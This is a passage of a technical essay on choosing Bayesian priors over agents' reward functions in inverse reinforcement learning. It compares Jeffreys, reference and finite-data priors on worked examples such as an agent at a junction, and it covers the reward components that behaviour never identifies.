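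Changing the temperature doesn't affect the order of the rewards, because dividing them all by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. The prior probability that the soft-optimal agent's best route at the junction goes left is therefore 2/3 at any temperature. Statements about the strength of a preference, such as "the agent cares a lot about parcels", do depend on α and on the unit of reward.

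### Perfect rationality

At a temperature of zero, only the sign of the reward gap affects behavior. The Fisher metric is therefore zero everywhere except at a gap of zero, where it is undefined because behavior jumps and has no derivative. Cao and colleagues point out that the optimal action tells us little about the reward, because we can raise that action's reward as much as we like without changing the agent's choice.

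One could instead give equal probability to every distinct behavior. Kass and Wasserman report that Jeffreys recommended equal probabilities for a finite list of possibilities, but we still have to decide what to list. If we list the possible runs at the junction, there are three, and two of them go left, so the probability of going left is 2/3. If we list complete policies, there are four, because an agent that goes right also has a plan for the junction it never reaches. Two of the four go left, so the probability is 1/2. For noisy agents, we get the same two answers: 2/3 by weighting states by visits and 1/2 by weighting them equally.

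Varying the environment can restore a continuous prior. Suppose a perfectly rational agent values an object at θ, and we offer it the object many times at prices drawn at random from a density f. After n offers, we know that θ lies between the highest price it accepted and the lowest price it refused, an interval of width roughly 2/(nf(θ)). Jeffreys' formula does not apply, but we can still give equal weight to equally distinguishable values, and the resulting prior density is f, the same as the density of the prices. If the observer cannot see the prices, the agent looks noisy, and for prices spread evenly between 0 and 1 the prior on θ becomes the arcsine law.

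### Two kinds of noisy agent

For Boltzmann-rational agents, the optimal values Q* have kinks where two later actions tie, so the Fisher metric is undefined there. If the only unknown at the junction is the reward θ₂ for taking the first exit, the Fisher information triples as θ₂ rises past zero, so the prior density jumps by a factor of √3. Ties have zero probability, so the prior is still well defined. It gives θ₂ a 66% probability of being positive, compared with 61% for a soft-optimal agent.

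If every reward function is allowed, both models of rationality can produce every policy with no zero probabilities, so they lead to the same prior over policies, but they attach different rewards to those policies. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the best route goes left exactly when the agent goes left more than half of the time, which has a prior probability of 71%. For a soft-optimal agent, the prior probability that the best route goes left is 67%. With ten exits instead of two, these probabilities rise to 99% for the Boltzmann-rational agent and 91% for the soft-optimal agent. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead of soft optimality therefore lowers the probability that the single route on the right is best from 9% to 1%.

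### When the rationality model is wrong

Real agents fit neither model exactly. Skalse and Abate prove necessary and sufficient conditions on how far an observed policy can depart from the perfectly optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal model before the inferences about the reward become faulty. They also cover wrong model parameters and small perturbations of the policy. Their conditions concern the assumed model of behavior, so they apply to any algorithm that uses it.

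Some errors in the assumed rationality are harmless for some purposes. Using the wrong temperature multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so their order stays the same. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality always concludes that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. This is correct whenever the agent chooses the best action most often, even if its choice probabilities don't follow the exponential formula.

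Confusing Boltzmann rationality with soft optimality can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose each exit at the junction leads to a total reward 0.5α higher than the corridor does. A Boltzmann-rational agent goes left, toward the exits, 62% of the time, so it takes each exit in 31% of its runs and ends in the corridor in the other 38%. An observer who assumes soft optimality compares the frequencies of complete runs and wrongly infers that the corridor is worth 0.19α more than either exit, and more data from the same environment makes the observer more certain of this.

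Rare actions cause a different problem, because a tiny departure from the assumed model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. An agent that takes an action once in 1,000 choices behaves almost exactly like one that takes it once in 100,000. Yet with two options, the inferred reward gap is 6.9α for the first agent and 11.5α for the second.

Skalse and Abate also review attempts to use more realistic models of rationality. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the models improved. It is harder to learn both the model of rationality and the reward from the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that degenerate solutions always exist if the learner favors the simplest joint explanation. For example, an agent that usually goes left might like left, or it might dislike left and reliably pick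 what it dislikes.

### Should a prior depend on the experiment?

Many statisticians object to any prior that depends on the planned experiment. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same two options and goes right nine times, then left. One observer had planned to watch ten choices, and another had planned to stop at the first left turn. Both have the same likelihood, p(1 − p)⁹, where p is the probability of going left, so under the likelihood principle they should draw the same conclusions. But Jeffreys' rule gives the first observer a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) and the second a prior proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), because the second plan yields more choices when p is small. The first observer then gives the next choice a 13.6% probability of being left, and the second gives it 9.5%.

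Kass and Wasserman also point out that conclusions can depend on the order of the experiments. Suppose each observer then runs the other's kind of experiment and again sees one left turn in ten choices. If each keeps updating from their own original prior, they predict a left turn with probabilities of 11.9% and 9.8%, although both have carried out both plans and seen two left turns in twenty choices. Applying the rule to the two experiments together gives a third prior, but to use it the observers would have needed to know the whole plan in advance.

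The objection seems especially strong for goals. How much a robot values parcels doesn't depend on whether someone later offers it one parcel or ten.

Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, accepts that genuine beliefs should not depend on the design of the experiment, but his reference priors do. With a single parameter and standard regularity conditions, they coincide with the Jeffreys prior. Bernardo (2011), in *Discussion of "Objective Priors"*, explains that reference priors depend on the design because they are defined using unlimited repetitions of the original experiment. He defends this by arguing that the priors are conventions for reporting results and don't describe anyone's beliefs. A researcher can publish the conclusions from the conventional prior alongside those from personal beliefs, so that readers can see how much the beliefs matter. Bernardo also suggests reporting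 results for several possible designs.

Kass and Wasserman mention another defense, that the choice of design can itself carry information. Someone who offers a robot ten parcels at a time may already suspect that a single parcel would hardly influence it. This partly explains the parcel example if an experimenter chose the stakes, but not if the robot happens to work where parcels come in tens.

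Bernardo's defense is strongest when there is a lot of data. For example, if the agent goes left 10 times in 100 choices, the two observers' predictions differ by less than half a percentage point. But the defense doesn't support using the prior before there is any data. Bernardo writes that only the posteriors can be interpreted as probabilities and that the priors are "merely technical devices" for deriving them. On his view, neither 69% nor 0.9% is the probability that an unobserved robot cares strongly about parcels.

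## Reference priors and the differences that behavior never reveals

Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979 to repair defects of Jeffreys' rule in problems with several parameters. They are built from the information that an observer expects to gain. Suppose the observer starts with a prior q(θ) and moves to a posterior q(θ | x) after seeing data x. The expected gain is

E[ log( q(θ | x) / q(θ) ) ],

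where θ is drawn from q and x from the model with that θ. This is the mutual information between the parameter and the data. A prior that is already concentrated near one value leaves little to learn, so its expected gain is small. A reference prior is the prior with the largest expected gain from n independent repetitions of the whole experiment, in the limit as n grows. Bernardo calls the quantity being maximized the missing information about θ.

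The limit is essential to the definition. For a single coin toss, the prior with the largest expected gain puts half its mass on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed one, and few people would accept that as a description of ignorance.

### When the result is Jeffreys' prior

Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, derives the limit for regular models, in which the posterior becomes approximately normal as data accumulate. With d parameters, the expected gain from n repetitions is approximately

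(d/2) log(n/2πe) + log C − KL(q ‖ J),

where J is the normalized Jeffreys prior and C is the integral of √det I(θ). Only the last term depends on q. The divergence is zero when q = J and positive otherwise, so the Jeffreys prior has the largest gain. For a coin, a uniform prior on p falls short by log π − 1, or about 0.14 natural units of information, and more tosses do not close the gap.

If C is infinite, there is no normalized J to compare with. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) handles this case by comparing priors on bounded parts of the parameter space. On each part, the reference prior must have at least as much missing information as any competing prior. It must also be permissible, meaning that every possible data set gives a proper posterior and that the posteriors computed on bounded parts approximate this posterior well on average.

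The Jeffreys prior on equivalence classes of rewards therefore meets Bernardo's criterion if the observer wants to learn about all of the agent's behavior at once. Bernardo's theory differs from Jeffreys' rule when the observer wants to learn something narrower.

### Why the question matters

Berger and colleagues write that they "know of no multivariable example" in which they would recommend Jeffreys' rule. One of their cases has m unknown means, each measured once with normal error of variance 1. Jeffreys' rule gives a constant prior, which works well for each mean separately. But as m grows, the posterior for the average of the squared means concentrates around a value that is too high by 2.

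Bernardo's remedy is to choose a quantity of interest θ, treat the remaining parameters as a nuisance, and apply the one-parameter method in sequence:

1. Hold θ fixed and find the reference prior for the nuisance parameters.
2. Use that prior to average them out, which leaves a model with θ as its only parameter.
3. Find the reference prior for θ in this smaller model.

The joint prior is the product of the two. If the prior in the first step is improper, we average over bounded ranges and then take a limit. The choice of θ, the quantity of interest, can greatly change the posterior. In an example from Bernardo, zoologists examine 225 of an island's 10,000 turtles and find that all 225 have a certain trait. If the quantity of interest is the number of turtles with the trait, the reference prior is uniform over the possible numbers, and the posterior probability that every turtle has it is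 only 2.3%. If the quantity of interest is whether every turtle has the trait, the prior probability that they all do is 1/2, and the posterior probability is 99.6%.

### The first choice as the quantity of interest

Recall the agent that either stops or moves on to a state with k further options. Let p be the probability of moving on. For k = 2, let q be the probability of taking the first exit after moving on. The Fisher matrix is diagonal, with entries

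1/(p(1 − p)) and p/(q(1 − q)).

When p is the quantity of interest, the prior on q for fixed p is proportional to √(p/(q(1 − q))). Since √p is constant here, normalizing removes it and leaves the arcsine law for q. Averaging over q then leaves a coin toss with probability p, so p also follows the arcsine law, with mean 1/2. Jeffreys' rule multiplies the same square roots but normalizes only at the end, so √p remains and gives more weight to agents that move on.

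The number of further options, k, affects only a factor that normalizing removes, so the mean of p is 1/2 for any k, whereas Jeffreys' rule gives k/(k + 1). If moving on leads to ten yes-or-no choices in a row, the mean probability of stopping is 1/2, compared with 1/1,025 under Jeffreys' rule. Observations also change predictions much more under the reference prior. If an agent with 999 further options stops in each of three runs, the predicted probability that it moves on in the next run is 12.5% under the reference prior and 99.3% under Jeffreys' rule.

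For k = 2, we can check this against a theorem in the paper by Berger and colleagues on overall priors. The theorem applies when the Fisher matrix is diagonal and each entry is a product f_i g_i, where f_i depends only on the i-th parameter and g_i only on the others. The reference prior is then proportional to √(f₁f₂⋯), whichever parameter is of interest and however the others are ordered. At the junction, f₁ = 1/(p(1 − p)), g₁ = 1, f₂ = 1/(q(1 − q)) and g₂ = p. The prior omits g₂, the source of the tilt, so p and q have independent arcsine laws. Weighting all states equally, instead of by visits, gives the same prior.

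### A different question, a different answer

The theorem covers p and q, but not every function of them. Suppose we want to know how often the agent takes the first exit, which has probability pq. The reference prior for this quantity is again the arcsine law, with mean 1/2. The second exit and stopping share the remaining probability, with a mean of 1/4 each, so the mean probability of moving on is 3/4.

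| Quantity of interest at the junction | Mean probability of moving on |
|---|---|
| How often the agent moves on | 1/2 |
| Which exit it takes after moving on | 1/2 |
| How often it takes the first exit | 3/4 |
| All the route probabilities at once (Jeffreys) | 2/3 |

Each of the three routes has a mean probability of 1/2 when it is the quantity of interest. These means add up to 3/2 rather than 1, so no single distribution over agents can agree with all three priors. The mean of 1/2 for moving on results from choosing moving on as the quantity of interest, and is not evidence of which behavior is more common among possible agents.

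With more routes, we also have to decide how to treat the ones that are not of interest. A junction with ten exits has eleven routes. If we take them one at a time, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to order the other ten after we choose the first. Every order gives the same prior for the first route, but different orders can give different priors for the rest.

Berger and colleagues look for overall priors, each of which could serve for all questions, and the junction fits two of their cases. Counts from repeated runs follow what they call a bivariate binomial distribution with parameters p and q, for which they recommend the two independent arcsine laws. The same counts also follow a multinomial distribution over three routes, for which they recommend a Dirichlet prior that treats all categories alike. Under that prior, the mean probability of moving on is 2/3. The two models contain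 the same probability distributions, but the recommendations differ because they are based on different parameters. Berger and colleagues accept that their approach needs parameters that are natural in some sense. For a policy, the choice probabilities in each state are a reasonable candidate, but Jeffreys' rule was attractive because it seemed to make such judgments unnecessary.

### The part of a reward that data cannot reach

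All these priors concern behavior. To extend them to rewards, we need a prior within each equivalence class. The junction has five rewards and three null directions. Fixing the rewards for going right and for the corridor at zero removes two of these directions. Write the other three rewards as

- −λ for going left;
- t₁ + λ for the first exit;
- t₂ + λ for the second exit.

The two routes through the junction have totals of t₁ and t₂ for every λ, so φ = (t₁, t₂) alone determines how a soft-optimal agent behaves. In a general MDP, φ can be the policy and λ the value function v in the formula of Cao and colleagues. (η and ν had these roles when we constructed the quotient space.) *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models* (2024) calls this kind of split a transparent reparameterization because it separates the parameters that affect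 the data from those that don't.

By the chain rule for mutual information, the expected gain also splits in two:

I(x; φ, λ) = I(x; φ) + I(x; λ | φ).

The second term is the information the data provide about λ once we know φ. Since p(x | φ, λ) = p(x | φ), this term is zero for every prior and any number of repetitions. The missing information depends only on the prior for φ, so every conditional prior on λ given φ is equally good by Bernardo's criterion, including one that puts all its mass on λ = 1,000.

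The same gap appears with a finite list of goals. Bernardo proves that the reference prior on a finite list is uniform when data can distinguish every pair of items. Suppose instead that goals A and B produce identical behavior and goal C produces different behavior. Data can then reveal only whether the goal is C. The missing information is largest, at one bit, when C has probability 1/2 and A and B share the other half in any proportion. A uniform prior on the three goals gives only 0.92 bits.

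### Making λ the quantity of interest

Perhaps the criterion ignores λ only because we have not asked about it. Following Bernardo's recipe with λ as the quantity of interest, we first hold λ fixed and find the reference prior for φ. This is the same for every λ, because λ does not affect the data. Averaging over φ then gives

p(x | λ) = ∫ p(x | φ) π(φ) dφ,

which does not contain λ. Any prior on λ gives an expected gain of zero, so the last step of the recipe has no unique answer.

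The explicit formula in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* fails for λ. It starts from an arbitrary prior π*, finds the posterior after n repetitions, and averages the logarithm of that posterior over the data. The influence of π* normally disappears as n grows, but the posterior for λ is always π* itself, so the formula returns the prior we started with. The theorem behind the formula excludes this case by requiring the posterior to concentrate on the true value.

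We could instead search all joint priors on φ and λ for the one with the largest expected gain about λ, but the priors this search finds achieve their gain by assuming a link between λ and φ. Suppose that λ is either 3 or −3. One prior sets λ = 3 if the agent prefers the first exit and λ = −3 if it prefers the second, with each case equally likely. Watching which exit the agent prefers then reveals λ, and the expected gain approaches one bit, the maximum for a two-valued parameter. The prior with the opposite link has the same expected gain but leads to the opposite conclusion from the same data.

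*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) studies how a prior can make data informative about a parameter that the likelihood does not identify. One of its methods averages out the identified parameter using its prior conditional on the unidentified one. In the reward example, this would help if we had reason to believe that agents with different values of λ also tend to have different values of φ. An engineer who knows how a robot was trained may have such a reason. Bernardo's criterion cannot supply one, because it gives a link between λ and φ the same score as the reverse link.

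### A disagreement that more data cannot settle

By Bayes' rule,

π(λ | φ, x) = p(x | φ) π(λ | φ) / p(x | φ) = π(λ | φ).

Data can change our beliefs about φ, and therefore our overall beliefs about λ if the prior links the two. But the distribution of λ for a given φ stays the same as in the prior.

Suppose t₁ = t₂ = 0 and α = 1. With λ = 3, the agent receives a reward of −3 for going left and 3 at either exit. With λ = −3, the signs are reversed. Every route totals zero under both goals, so a soft-optimal agent behaves identically under either. If one modeler initially gives the two goals probabilities of 50% and 50%, and another gives them 90% and 10%, observing ten million runs leaves both modelers' probabilities unchanged.

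Now suppose someone bricks up both exits, so that going left ends the run immediately. The agent goes left with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ)), which is 4.7% under the first goal and 95.3% under the second. The first modeler gives a left turn a probability of 50%, and the second gives it 13.8%. Data from the changed environment would quickly bring their beliefs closer together. A single left turn there would reduce the probability of the first goal from 50% to 5% for the first modeler, and from 90% to 31% for the second.

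Statisticians and economists know this problem from models in which the data identify a set of parameter values instead of a single one. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian analysis is always possible with a proper prior, but that for some quantities the prior and posterior are identical. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the limit of unlimited data, where the data determine the set of possible values and the prior determines how probability is spread within it.

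### Flat priors and cutoffs

The simplest prior for λ is a constant density over the whole real line, which has infinite mass. Because observations carry no information about λ, its posterior has the same constant density after any number of runs, so the prior is not permissible. Infinite mass is often harmless in other problems. For example, a constant prior on the mean of a normal distribution gives a proper posterior after one observation.

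Restricting λ to the range from −c to c makes the prior proper, but conclusions then depend on c. The probability that |λ| > 10 is 0 if c = 10 and 90% if c = 100. Berger and colleagues argue in their paper on overall priors that vague but proper priors can be more dangerous than constant ones for this reason. When a posterior is improper, the computation usually fails to converge, which exposes the problem, whereas a cutoff gives a definite answer that may be essentially arbitrary.

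The result also depends on which quantity we cut off. For the agent that treats all routes alike, if λ is uniform between −1 and 1, the average probability of going left after someone bricks up the exits is 50%. If instead the soft value of reaching the junction, λ + log 2, is uniform between −1 and 1, the average probability is 66%.

### Equal room for every policy

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose the cutoff so that it doesn't favor some policies over others. They want to use an expert's behavior in one environment to choose a policy for another, possibly with added constraints. Many rewards fit the expert's behavior, so they look for the policy that loses the least reward on average across them.

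A common choice of prior is uniform over all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can give some policies more weight than others. With two options, the pairs of rewards that differ by Δ form a line segment of length √2(2 − |Δ|). The segment for a difference of 0 is 20 times as long as the one for a difference of 1.9, and differences above 2 are impossible.

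Their alternative bounds values and advantages instead of rewards. For soft-optimal agents, the set contains every reward function whose soft value lies between −C₁ and C₁ in every state and whose soft advantages, which equal α log π(a | s), lie between −C₂ and C₂. The class of reward functions in the set that produce a given policy then has the same volume for every policy that meets the second bound, because in the formula of Cao and colleagues, changing the policy shifts the class without changing its shape.

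A prior that gives each class equal volume can still favor some behavior over others. For one choice between two options, a uniform prior on this set makes the reward gap uniform up to a limit of about C₂. If C₂ = 10α, the prior puts 54% of its probability on agents that choose their favorite more than 99% of the time. That share rises to 95% if C₂ = 100α, compared with 13% under the Jeffreys prior. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this problem because they first assume that the expert's policy is known, then estimate it from data without a prior on policies. Combining their rule for dividing probability within a class with a Jeffreys or reference prior on the classes would give a proper prior on complete reward functions.

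The main result is that the policy with the smallest average loss is optimal for the average reward function, so it is enough to average the reward functions. This holds because the loss from a policy is the best attainable reward minus the reward the policy collects. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is linear in the reward function. For soft-optimal experts, the average reward function is log π(a | s), up to scale, because the possible value functions are spread symmetrically around zero and cancel. For Boltzmann-rational experts, it is log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the largest action probability in that state. For perfectly rational experts, it is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others, in the states the expert visits.

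Lazzati and Metelli also show how to estimate these averages from recorded behavior. The data their guarantee requires to estimate log π(a | s) to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε² and to the inverse of the smallest action probability the method allows for.

In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the average reward function is also optimal for the true one, but this is not guaranteed in other environments. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions, so that the action for moving left moved the agent right. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions, even though those actions now led the opposite way. This is expected from rewards of the form log π, which assign value to the action itself instead of to where it leads. An expert who wanted to reach a particular square would have switched to the opposite arrow.

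Lazzati and Metelli call their prior a mathematical tool and do not claim that experts' rewards follow it. They also show that the prior may no longer treat policies equally in the new environment.

### One reward function for each class

Another option is to choose one standard member of each class. This amounts to a prior on λ with all its mass at one point, so it treats λ as known with certainty even though it is unknown.

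Different conventions lead to different members. For the agent that treats all routes alike, choosing the rewards with the smallest sum of squares gives λ = 0, so every reward is zero. Choosing the reward function whose soft value is zero in every state gives one equivalent to λ = −log 2, under which the agent likes going left and dislikes both exits. With the exits blocked, the first convention predicts that the agent will go left 1/2 of the time, and the second predicts 2/3. Lazzati and Metelli's average is the second reward function. Their method then maximizes reward without noise, so the resulting policy would always go left.

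A standard form can help with computation and with comparing reward functions, as in EPIC and STARC. It can also express a substantive assumption, such as that goals concern outcomes more often than the steps leading to them. That assumption needs separate justification, because behavior in the original environment fits every reward function with the same standard form equally well.

### Reporting a range

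The last option is not to choose a prior on λ. In econometrics, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) developed this approach in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* to avoid needing what they call an "unrevisable prior". *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes the construction, which combines a single prior on φ with every possible conditional distribution of λ within each identified set. This gives a collection of posteriors, from which one can report the lowest and highest probability of any hypothesis. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) calls these the posterior lower and upper probabilities.

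For the agent at the junction, the width of the range depends on how many exits are blocked. If someone bricks up both exits, the probability of going left can be anything between 0 and 1. But if someone bricks up only one, λ cancels along the remaining left route, and an agent that treated all routes alike goes left exactly half of the time. Some predictions about new environments therefore need no prior on λ, namely those whose range is a single value.

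Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If we assume that neither exit has a negative reward, then λ cannot be negative for this agent, which therefore goes left at most half the time after someone bricks up both exits. Economists often make assumptions of this kind, for instance about the direction in which a shock moves prices.

The range also lets us separate two sources of uncertainty. Suppose we constrain the soft value of reaching the junction to lie between −1 and 1, as Lazzati and Metelli's set would with C₁ = 1, and use the reference prior for the probability of going left. We then ask how often the agent would go left after someone bricks up both exits.

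| Observed runs | Range that has at least 90% probability under every prior on λ |
|---|---|
| 20 left turns in 30 | 28% to 91% |
| 2,000 left turns in 3,000 | 41% to 85% |
| Unlimited, with 2/3 left turns | 42% to 84% |

Almost all of the uncertainty that remains after 3,000 runs comes from λ. A single prior on λ would hide this by giving a precise prediction. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that the same has happened with models of how shocks spread through an economy. In some applications, robust methods showed that much of the apparent information in the standard posterior came from the conditional prior.

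Even when a range is too wide to guide a decision, one can prepare for the worst case within it. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that the worst posterior expected loss over all these priors equals the posterior average of the worst loss for each φ. For rewards, we would draw a policy from the posterior, find the reward function in that policy's class that gives our decision the largest loss, and average those losses over many draws. Lazzati and Metelli object that worst-case methods can be too cautious and hard to compute. They also note that the worst case is infinite unless the rewards are bounded, so a cutoff is needed here too.

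One can also treat the set itself as the unknown. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) does this for models of discrete choices, and the Jeffreys prior on equivalence classes is likewise a prior over sets, since each class is a set of reward functions. The approach also tests the model, because a high posterior probability that the set is empty means that the assumptions conflict with the data. With one environment and unrestricted rewards, the set is never empty, since any policy with no zero probabilities has a reward function that fits it, but with two environments it can be. For example, if an agent facing the same two options goes left 73% of the time in one building and 95% in another, no single reward gap at a fixed temperature fits both.

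## Reward parameters that behavior reveals only weakly

Some rewards affect behavior so slightly that estimating them takes a lot of data. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 chooses between two options that differ only in a reward θ. If the reward comes immediately, the options differ in value by θ. If it comes 50 steps later, they differ by 0.9⁵⁰θ, or about 0.005θ. Near θ = 0, a choice involving the delayed reward provides (0.9⁵⁰)², or about 0.00003, times as much Fisher information about θ as a choice involving the immediate one. At temperature α = 1, we need four choices to estimate the immediate reward with a standard error of 1, and about 150,000 to estimate the delayed reward equally well.

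### When weak parameters distort the prior

A small factor like this does not by itself distort the prior on the other parameters. Suppose every run contains two separate choices, one for an immediate reward θ₁ and one for a delayed reward θ₂. The Fisher matrix is diagonal, so the joint density is a function of θ₁ times a function of θ₂. The second function has the same integral for every θ₁, so it cancels when we normalize, and the prior on θ₁ is the same as if we had left θ₂ out.

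Whether a direction counts as weak also depends on the range of rewards we allow. If θ₂ can be any number, a large enough reward outweighs any delay. The line of possible values then has a Fisher length of π, as it does without the delay, and the prior spreads out until the median of |θ₂| is 342. But if θ₂ must lie between −1 and 1, the line has a length of only 0.005, compared with 0.96 for the immediate reward. These lengths are in standard deviations for a single observed choice. Observing n choices multiplies them by √n, so the short line reaches one standard deviation after about 38,000 choices.

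A problem arises when the volume of the weak directions varies with a strong parameter. Suppose an agent goes left with probability p and otherwise goes right, which ends the run. After going left, it makes 25 trivial choices, each between two options whose rewards differ by at most 0.001α. The agent picks each option between 49.975% and 50.025% of the time, and we would need about a million observations of a single choice to tell those two extremes apart.

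We see the trivial choices only after a left turn, so each of these directions has a length proportional to √p. Together they multiply the prior density by p^(25/2) and a tiny constant, which cancels when the prior is normalized. Without the trivial choices, p would follow the arcsine law, which has a mean of 1/2, but they raise the mean to 26/27, or 96%. Even after the agent goes right in ten runs out of ten, we would still predict a left turn in the next run with probability 55%, compared with 4.5% under the arcsine law. The prior in the branching example is tilted in the same way, but the further options there could differ in ways that an observer would soon notice.

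In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2023) call the volume of the weak directions the irrelevant co-volume. When the Fisher matrix splits into a strong block and a weak block, the prior on the strong parameters is the Jeffreys density for the strong block multiplied by this co-volume. A reference prior with p as the quantity of interest would remove the co-volume, but we would have to say in advance which parameter matters.

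### The size of the bias

Abbott and Machta's simplest example is a shape 50 standard deviations long that tapers to a point at one end. It has 25 other dimensions, whose width grows from 0 at the point to 1 at the far end. Only the position along the length is measurable in practice. Jeffreys' rule gives this position, measured from the point, a density proportional to its 25th power, because the cross section grows that way. If we measure a position of 10, the posterior mean is about 12, so the dimensions too thin to observe have shifted the estimate by two standard deviations.

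The main example is a radioactive source containing equal amounts of several isotopes with unknown decay rates. An observer records the total activity at 26 points in time, with noise equal to a tenth of the initial activity. The data stay the same while the number of isotopes in the model rises from 1 to 26. With 3 isotopes, the Jeffreys prior gives a reasonable fit. With 26, the center of the posterior is more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit, and the observer can expect to learn less than one bit from the experiment.

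To score priors without relying on one set of data, Abbott and Machta define the bias pressure at θ as

b(θ) = KL(p(x | θ) ‖ p(x)) − I(x; θ).

Here p(x) is the prior's prediction for the data, and I(x; θ) is the mutual information, the average of the first term over the prior. A large positive value means the prior gives too little weight to predictions like those of θ. The largest value is over 500 bits for the 26 isotopes, and about 14 and 28 bits for two models of enzyme reactions with 3 and 8 unknown rates.

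More data would eventually make the weak directions measurable, but repeating an experiment M times multiplies lengths in every direction by only √M, so closing a gap of 10¹⁰ in length takes 10²⁰ repetitions. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) puts the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for the 26 isotopes at about 10⁻⁵⁰. Raising it to 1 would take about 10⁵⁰ repetitions, far more than the number of seconds since the universe began. Abbott and Machta find that some bias remains at the edges of the parameter space even in the limit of infinite data, although the expected information comes to match that of the best prior.

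Cosmologists use Jeffreys' rule to remove a bias of the opposite kind. With a flat prior, averaging over a nuisance parameter multiplies the posterior by that parameter's remaining uncertainty, which is proportional to 1/√I. This favors values of the main parameters that leave the nuisance parameter uncertain. The Jeffreys density contains a factor of √I, and *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (2026) notes that the two factors cancel for nuisance parameters that appear linearly in a model. The cancellation requires enough data to confine the nuisance parameter to a small part of its range. If the range is much shorter than one standard deviation, the likelihood barely changes across it, so averaging produces no factor of 1/√I to cancel, and the prior's √I distorts the result.

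None of these models involves rewards, so extending the finding to goals is an inference. The conditions for it are present, since discounting, small stakes and rarely visited states all make rewards hard to measure, and an agent's stronger preferences determine which states it visits. The agent with 25 trivial choices shows that the bias can be large. Its size in realistic environments would depend on how much the co-volume varies there, which we can't infer from the results for isotopes and enzymes.

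### Priors for a limited amount of data

In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018) propose a different prior. They keep Bernardo's criterion of maximum expected information but apply it to the number of observations that will actually be made, rather than to the limit of unlimited repetitions. The resulting prior is still independent of the parameterization and is usually discrete, with all its mass on a finite number of points.

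For a single choice between two options, as for the single coin toss, the best prior puts half its mass on each deterministic policy, always left or always right. At a positive temperature, these policies require reward gaps of plus and minus infinity, so a prior over finite reward functions can come arbitrarily close to the maximum information but never reach it. If we limit the gap to some range, the best prior puts half its mass at each end.

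For two observed choices, the prior assigns 44% probability to the agent always going left, 44% to it always going right, and 12% to it choosing either direction with equal probability. After one left turn and one right turn, we would be certain that the agent is exactly indifferent. After two left turns, we would assign a 94% probability to the agent always going left.

Mattingly and colleagues find that the number of points grows roughly as the 4/3 power of the Fisher length, so for repeated choices between two options, eight times as many observations give about four times as many points. *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017) describes how the points crowd together as observations increase, with their density approaching the Jeffreys prior.

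With several parameters, the number of dimensions the prior covers depends on the data. Mattingly and colleagues demonstrate this for two isotopes measured at two times. When the noise is high, the prior puts weight only on sources that never decay and sources that decay at once. With less noise, it also includes sources whose isotopes have equal decay rates, and with still less, the two rates can differ freely. Going from one measurable dimension to two takes about 50 times as much data, which they compare to the difference between a week's data and a year's.

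In the 26-isotope experiment, this prior avoids the bias almost completely, and extra isotopes hardly change what the observer can expect to learn. Because the prior is hard to compute, Quinn and colleagues suggest an easier approximation, which gives each possible data set a weight proportional to the highest probability that any parameter value assigns to it, then places that weight on the best-fitting parameter value. For two choices, counted by the number of left turns, this gives 40% to each deterministic policy and 20% to the fair coin toss, close to the exact answer. In *Deep Reference Priors*, Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2022) approximated a finite-data prior for neural networks that tell handwritten 3s from 5s. They represented the prior with 3,000 networks, which they adjusted until the networks' predictions were far apart.

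### What a finite-data prior would mean for goals

A finite-data prior works well for the agent with 25 trivial choices. Over ten runs, those choices could provide at most about 0.00003 nats of information, so the best prior for ten runs treats the first choice almost as if the trivial ones did not exist. We do not have to specify beforehand which choices are trivial.

The prior proposed by Mattingly and colleagues has the drawback of concentrating on extreme goals, such as infinitely strong preferences. They defend it as a way to choose a simple model that captures what can be learned from the data, not as a statement about which parameter values are probable. They acknowledge that a discrete prior will probably exclude the true value.

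The truth may lie between the prior's points. Quinn and colleagues reply that if more data will arrive, we should have used the prior for the larger amount from the start. They compare the gaps between points along a measurable direction to rounding a measurement to a sensible number of digits. They also point out that successful theories often set parameters to values known to be wrong. For example, quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, ignores all other forces and still makes extremely accurate predictions.

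These replies are less convincing for goals. A physicist usually knows how much data an experiment will produce, but someone who wants a prior over the goals of future agents may have no particular number of observations in mind. If the number is zero, every prior has an expected gain of zero, and the criterion gives no basis for choosing between them.

Another problem with the comparison to simplified physical theories is that a parameter we can safely ignore in one experiment may matter in another. Mattingly and colleagues accept that a different kind of experiment can justify a different simple model. For example, a prize 50 steps away hardly affects an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, but the same prize one step away in another environment may decide what the agent does. A prior that leaves out the prize because it hardly matters in the first environment can therefore lead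 to poor predictions in the second.

### Rewards computed by neural networks

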